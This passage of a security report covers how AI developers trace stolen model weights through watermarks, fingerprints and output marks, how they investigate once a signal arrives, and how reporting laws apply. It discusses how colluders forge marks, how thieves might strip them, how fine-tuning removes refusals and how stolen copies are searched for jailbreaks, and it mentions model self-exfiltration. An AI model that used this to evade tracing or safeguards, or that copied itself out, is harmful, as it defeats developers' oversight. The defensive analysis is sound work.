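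In the latest rulings, from 25 September 2026, Judge Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony, although O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration. Deel had alleged that O'Brien was a whistleblower whom Rippling had pressured into telling a false story, which Rippling denies. The case continues, and Breyer has not decided whether the spying allegations are true.

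### A different mark for each recipient

Giving each recipient a slightly different copy also works for model weights. After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety pointed to the film industry, which marks the preview copies it sends to critics. A developer could likewise mark the copies of a model it sends to customers, researchers or cloud companies. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked Miqu file carried a watermark.

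A mark of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ copies. A developer with 40 recipients needs six bits, because five give only 32 combinations. If a marked copy leaks, the developer can read the bits to learn whose copy it was. The recipient may be innocent, though, because a hacker could have stolen the file from them.

Recipients who work together can alter the mark. If two of them subtract one copy's weights from the other's, they can see where their marks differ and change those places however they like. Suppose recipient 5 has the mark 000101 and recipient 6 has 000110, which differ only in the last two bits. By mixing their copies, they can produce 000111, the mark of recipient 7, and the developer would accuse someone who had nothing to do with the leak.

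In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that resists collusion between recipients. For each position in the mark, the developer secretly picks a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient by how well their bits match it. Matching a value that few recipients have earns the most points. An innocent recipient's score stays around zero, because chance alone decides their matches. The colluders can only mix bits they already have, so their scores rise on average, and at least one usually stands out.

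This protection requires a much longer mark. In Tardos's original version the number of bits is:

100 × c² × ln(n/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

Here c is the largest number of colluders the developer wants to withstand, n is the number of recipients, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. With 40 recipients and ε of 0.1%, the mark needs 4,400 bits to withstand two colluders, 17,600 for four and 110,000 for ten. Later researchers cut these lengths roughly tenfold, but doubling the number of colluders still makes the mark four times as long.

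A model with billions of weights has room for marks that can identify a stolen copy, but it is harder to make each bit of a mark survive when the thief alters the model.

### Hiding a mark in the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a 128-bit watermark that records when a copy of a model was made and where, such as the data centre or server. The watermark could help a developer trace copies stolen from its own machines or from its customers.

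The method makes tiny changes to a large number of randomly chosen weights. The size of each change is:

γ = 6σ ÷ √R

σ is the typical spread of the weights in that layer, and R is the number of weights chosen. If R is a million, each weight changes by only 0.6% of σ, which is too little to detect in any single weight. But the developer knows which weights it raised and which it lowered, so it can add the raised ones and subtract the lowered ones. The changes then add up to 6,000σ, about six times the 1,000σ or so left by natural variation, which mostly cancels out.

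Brown and colleagues also designed the changes to avoid the direction in which further training would probably push the weights, and added extra bits for correcting errors. Inserting the mark took about a tenth of a second on one AI chip. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

This is promising, but the test was mild. It covered one layer of one model and only 1.2 million tokens of further training. Zhu and colleagues could still link Llemma to Llama 2, without any planted mark, after 750 billion tokens of further training. Brown and colleagues also did not test the mark against a thief who was trying to remove it. A thief could, for example, move the marked weights by reordering the model's hidden units, though the developer could probably restore the order by comparing the file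 with its original.

The developer needs the suspect's weights to read this mark. The mark's 128 bits are enough to give each recipient a unique ID for any realistic number of recipients, but Tardos's original code would have to be spread over about 35 such marks to work against even two colluders.

### Inserted fingerprints

A developer can instead train its model to memorize something unusual, then test whether a suspect model has memorized it too. Researchers often call this planted material a fingerprint, although the developer has to add it before the theft, unlike the traits in the previous section.

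The simplest mark is a secret question with a set answer, trained into the model. But a thief can screen for strange questions, and further training may erase the response. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) avoids set answers and uses ordinary text.

1. The developer trains its model repeatedly on 100 ordinary passages, such as news reports.
2. It trains a separate reference model on 1,000 similar passages.
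3. To test a suspect, it rewrites about 30% of each planted passage and compares the probability the suspect gives to the original wording with the probability it gives to the rewritten versions. A model that has memorised the passage strongly prefers the original.
4. It subtracts the reference model's preference, because some wording is natural to any model.

The test then counts how many of the 100 passages the suspect model seems to remember, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of passages the model never saw. Unaltered copies seemed to remember 97% to 100% of the passages. Xu and colleagues then trained the marked models further on three public sets of instructions, as a thief might. The table gives the lowest and highest results across those three sets.

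| Planted material | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverTracer, AG News passages | 72–90% | 76–79% | 18–89% | 19–38% |
| EverTracer, XSum passages | 82–93% | 96–98% | 15–94% | 91–96% |
| IF, unusual questions with set answers | 25–50% | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |
| HashChain, natural questions with set answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of passages or questions, not of stolen models, so even EverTracer's worst result, 15 of 100 passages, may be useful. A model that wasn't stolen should appear to have memorized about five of the 100. If the passages behave independently, the chance that it appears to have memorized 15 or more is about one in 7,000. But the results range from 15% to 98%, so a developer can't predict how well a mark will survive without knowing what the thief will do.

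Xu and colleagues could still detect the fingerprint after merging the marked Mistral model with another model, even when the marked one made up only 10% of the mix. Deleting parts of the Llama 2 model lowered the result to between 13% and 72%, depending on the method. The test also needs token probabilities, which a rival's service may not reveal. Xu and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to erase memorised text, but Nasery and colleagues' success against ten other fingerprinting schemes suggests that such attempts would have a fair chance of working.

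### Marked answers in a distilled model

A mark in the weights won't reveal distillation, but the developer can mark the model's answers instead.

One common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the possible next tokens into two equal groups, called green and red, and then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Ordinary text is about half green, while marked text has more green tokens than chance would produce. A model trained on enough marked text picks up a weak form of the same bias.

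The developer can look for that preference by collecting the rival's answers and counting green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the strength of the evidence is:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Suppose the rival's answers are 51% green. In 1,000 tokens, z is only 0.6, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens, z is 6.3, and the chance of such an excess in unmarked text is below one in a billion. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta used access to a second model's weights to detect that it had been trained on marked text. Their p-value was below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark.

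A positive result doesn't prove deliberate distillation, because the rival may have picked up marked answers from the web. The developer could reduce this problem by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. If that key's pattern appeared in a rival's model, the marked text probably came from those accounts. The developer could also give these accounts a few harmless but peculiar answers, as Google did with its nonsense searches, though it would risk misleading customers it had wrongly suspected.

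This kind of mark usually comes from the software that picks each token, not from the weights. A thief who runs stolen weights on different software therefore produces unmarked answers, and a model trained on those answers is unmarked too. A rival's model that closely resembles the developer's but has no trace of the mark gives some reason to suspect stolen weights, though the rival may have reworded the developer's marked answers before training on them.

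### What leading developers have said

AI developers have disclosed little about their decoys and marks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed laying traps for attackers as part of the monitoring its ASL-3 security standard calls for. It mentioned deception techniques as one option but did not describe any.

Google said in 2024 that it was watermarking text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID. OpenAI said the same year that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it. Both companies presented these systems as ways to recognise AI-written text, not to catch distillers.

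No leading developer is publicly known to have discovered a theft of its weights through a honeytoken or watermark. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their decoys secret, since a thief who knows where they are can avoid them. But announcing that decoys exist may do little harm, because the attackers in Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' experiment were most affected when they knew to expect deception.

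## What a developer can still establish and do once a signal arrives

When a developer gets an alert from a decoy, a call from the FBI or word of a file on a website, its staff have to decide whether to believe the signal, find out what the thief took, shut the thief out and warn the people affected. How much they can establish depends largely on how much evidence is left.

### The first days

The developer should stop deleting old logs without waiting to decide whether the signal is genuine. Many companies' systems erase the oldest logs every day to save space. If the security team spends ten days checking a tip while this continues, it loses the ten oldest days of logs, which may be the ones it needs. Cloud companies and suppliers delete logs too, so the developer should ask them to stop.

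A signal is easiest to judge if it includes something the developer can look up, such as a date, an internet address, an account or a file. A vague warning from a government agency still deserves a thorough search, because the agent who gives it may know more than they can say. An anonymous boast about a theft deserves much less effort if it comes without a sample of the stolen material. Someone could be impersonating an agent, so the developer should confirm a warning by calling the agency on its published number.

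Once staff have confirmed a detail, they can use it to search past records. If a leaked file matches a snapshot of the model saved on 3 May, they can list every account that has opened the snapshot since then. If the detail is a name, they can review that person's past activity, as Google did with Linwei Ding.

Some useful records last longer than ordinary logs. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets intruders return to a network). Suspected Chinese spies had used it against American law firms, software providers and technology companies. In several cases the intruders had already removed it from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. Windows servers also keep a record of login attempts from other machines, and this record often goes back much further than their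 main logs.

Other traces are slight, such as a log reproduced by Yoder and colleagues that shows an intruder cloning a virtual server and deleting the clone 28 minutes later. In several other cases, intruders logged in to internal code repositories with valid credentials and downloaded whole collections of code. At an AI developer, such a download could expose algorithmic secrets.

### A signal on day 393

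The intruders who used BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for an average of 393 days, while Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and learns of such an intrusion on day 393, its logs start on day 303 and cover about 23% of the intrusion. The company has no logs of the break-in or of anything the intruders copied in the first ten months. For this reason, Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the intruders had got in.

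A signal that comes after the intruder has left is worse still:

share on record = (days of logs kept − days since the intrusion ended) ÷ length of the intrusion

| Logs kept for | Signal on the last day of a 393-day intrusion | Signal 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 23% | 8% |
| 180 days | 46% | 31% |
| 365 days | 93% | 78% |
| 730 days | 100% | 100% |

With 90 days of logs, a signal that arrives three months after the intruder leaves finds nothing on record at all.

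Searching the logs for a small part of the intrusion and finding nothing is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the intruder copied the weights, that the copying was equally likely to happen on any day of the intrusion, and that the logs would have shown it. Finding nothing in the logs for 23% of the intrusion lowers the chance only to about 44%.

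This is why Mandiant warns that companies with gaps in their logs may be "forced to assume and disclose a worst-case data theft". A company can't honestly assure customers that their data is safe if its logs are missing for most of the time an intruder could reach that data. The same applies to model weights, since an intruder copying at only 10 megabits per second could take about 33 terabytes in the 303 days without logs.

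Even when assuming the worst, the developer can rule out some models. The intruder can't have taken a model that didn't exist yet, or one on machines they couldn't reach. Old bills for outgoing data may also rule out a model, if no month's total was large enough to include a copy of it. The developer should plan as if every remaining model was stolen, though it can say publicly that it does not know.

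Mandiant advises companies to keep logs longer and to send them immediately to a central store, where an intruder who controls one machine can't wipe them. Keeping every log for years would be expensive, but a list of who opened the weights is tiny compared with a record of all network traffic, so a developer could keep that list for as long as it keeps the model.

### Closing the route

Closing the route too slowly gives the thief time to copy more, but an incomplete attempt can warn them and leave them inside. In one case Yoder and colleagues describe, the intruder installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun investigating, and programmed it to stay silent until a date months later. The intruders typically held two or more other devices in reserve, and they sometimes read the email of developers and system administrators.

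Investigators should therefore avoid discussing the case on company email, find every way in before they act, if they can, and then close all of them at once. They should also keep searching for months afterwards. But if the weights may still be leaving the network, investigators should cut the connection immediately, even if this alerts the intruder, because the developer can't get back what the intruder copies in the meantime.

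### What the developer can undo

| What the thief has | What the developer can do | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A password or key | Cancel it and issue another | Anything the thief already copied with it |
| Access to a model through a supplier | Close the accounts | The answers the thief has collected |
| Files, if the thief is known and within a court's reach | Seek an order to return them and not use them | Hidden copies, and what the thief remembers |
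| The weights, if the thief is unknown | Look for copies and request takedowns | The thief's ability to run the model |

Cancelling a stolen key stops it from working, because the developer's own system checks it. But a stolen weights file works without any contact with the developer, so changes to the developer's own machines don't affect the thief's copy.

Encryption protects a stolen file only if the thief did not also get the key. If the thief doesn't have the key, the developer has to protect or destroy it. Re-encrypting the developer's own files with a new key would not help, because the old key would still open the stolen file.

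A court order depends on the developer knowing whom to name and on that person cooperating. xAI says its former engineer Xuechen Li did not fully cooperate. An order can still make a company more hesitant to use a training method that a new employee remembers from a previous job.

### What late knowledge is still good for

A developer that knows its weights were stolen can prepare for what the thief might do with them. Further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so the developer can train its own copy this way, on an isolated machine, and measure what the stolen model could help someone do. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use it to search widely used programs for flaws and report them to the programs' makers before the thief exploits them.

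The thief can also search the stolen copy, unobserved, for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and then try them on the developer's public service. Once the developer knows about the theft, it can add separate filters to that service or replace the model sooner.

A developer may need to delay some plans and bring others forward. It might postpone training its next model until it has closed the route the thief used, since otherwise the thief could take that model too. If it had been withholding the stolen model because of its hacking ability, it now has a reason to give defenders access sooner, because at least one possible attacker already has the model. The delay between the theft and the signal makes all these steps less valuable, because the thief may have been using the model for a year, but most are still worth taking while the model remains among the more capable ones.

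A developer that discovers a theft five years later may still be able to sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal trade-secret law in the United States, gives an owner three years to sue from the date it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. But if a developer ignores a credible warning, the three years may run from the date of that warning.

The developer can also warn others, starting with customers and partners whose data the intruder could reach. Early findings usually understate a loss, so the first notice should list what investigators have not yet checked. The same intruder may also be inside other companies. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM intruders never used the same control domain against two victims, so a list of suspicious addresses would help them very little. A description of the intruders' behavior, such as cloning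 servers at night, would be more useful.

### When the legal clocks start

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of weights is such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so developers generally don't have to report a theft that hurts nobody. They have 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A separate provision covers disasters, such as one in which a model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

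New York's RAISE Act will apply the same condition as California's law when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review reports that the version the governor signed in December 2025 made the theft of weights reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later narrowed this. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes the theft reportable only if it results in death or injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

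The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not make reporting depend on injury. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both a thief copying the weights and a model copying itself. But the five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's "involvement", a word that describes a model used in an attack better than a model that was stolen. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. An ordinary theft of weights probably counts, but a signatory could dispute that.

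| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Probably a report |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |

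Outside news can start New York's reporting clock before the developer has confirmed anything, because the clock depends on what facts the developer has learned, regardless of their source. If police call at noon on a Monday with good evidence that somebody used a stolen copy of the model to injure a person, the developer would have until noon on Thursday to report the incident. In California, the developer could argue that it had not "discovered" the incident until it had matched the copy to its own model, since SB 53 doesn't define the word. That argument would be weak if the developer had put off checking.

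The EU code goes further and commits signatories to looking for outside signals. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other outsiders to report incidents. A signatory could therefore hardly claim that it had no duty to examine a widely reported but unconfirmed leak.

In both states, the injury condition makes the duty to report depend heavily on outsiders, because the developer's own logs won't show that a stolen copy hurt anyone. The developer has to hear about the injury from somebody else and then connect it to the copy. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to California through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 requires the state to review developers' reports but only permits it to review reports from the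 public.

California may expand its incident reporting rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In September 2026 the governor ordered officials to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). As of mid-November, SB 53 was still the law in force.

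A developer can meet these deadlines even if its logs have expired. Both state laws let it amend a report later. Under the EU code, signatories can give approximate dates and should record what they don't yet know. They should then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.
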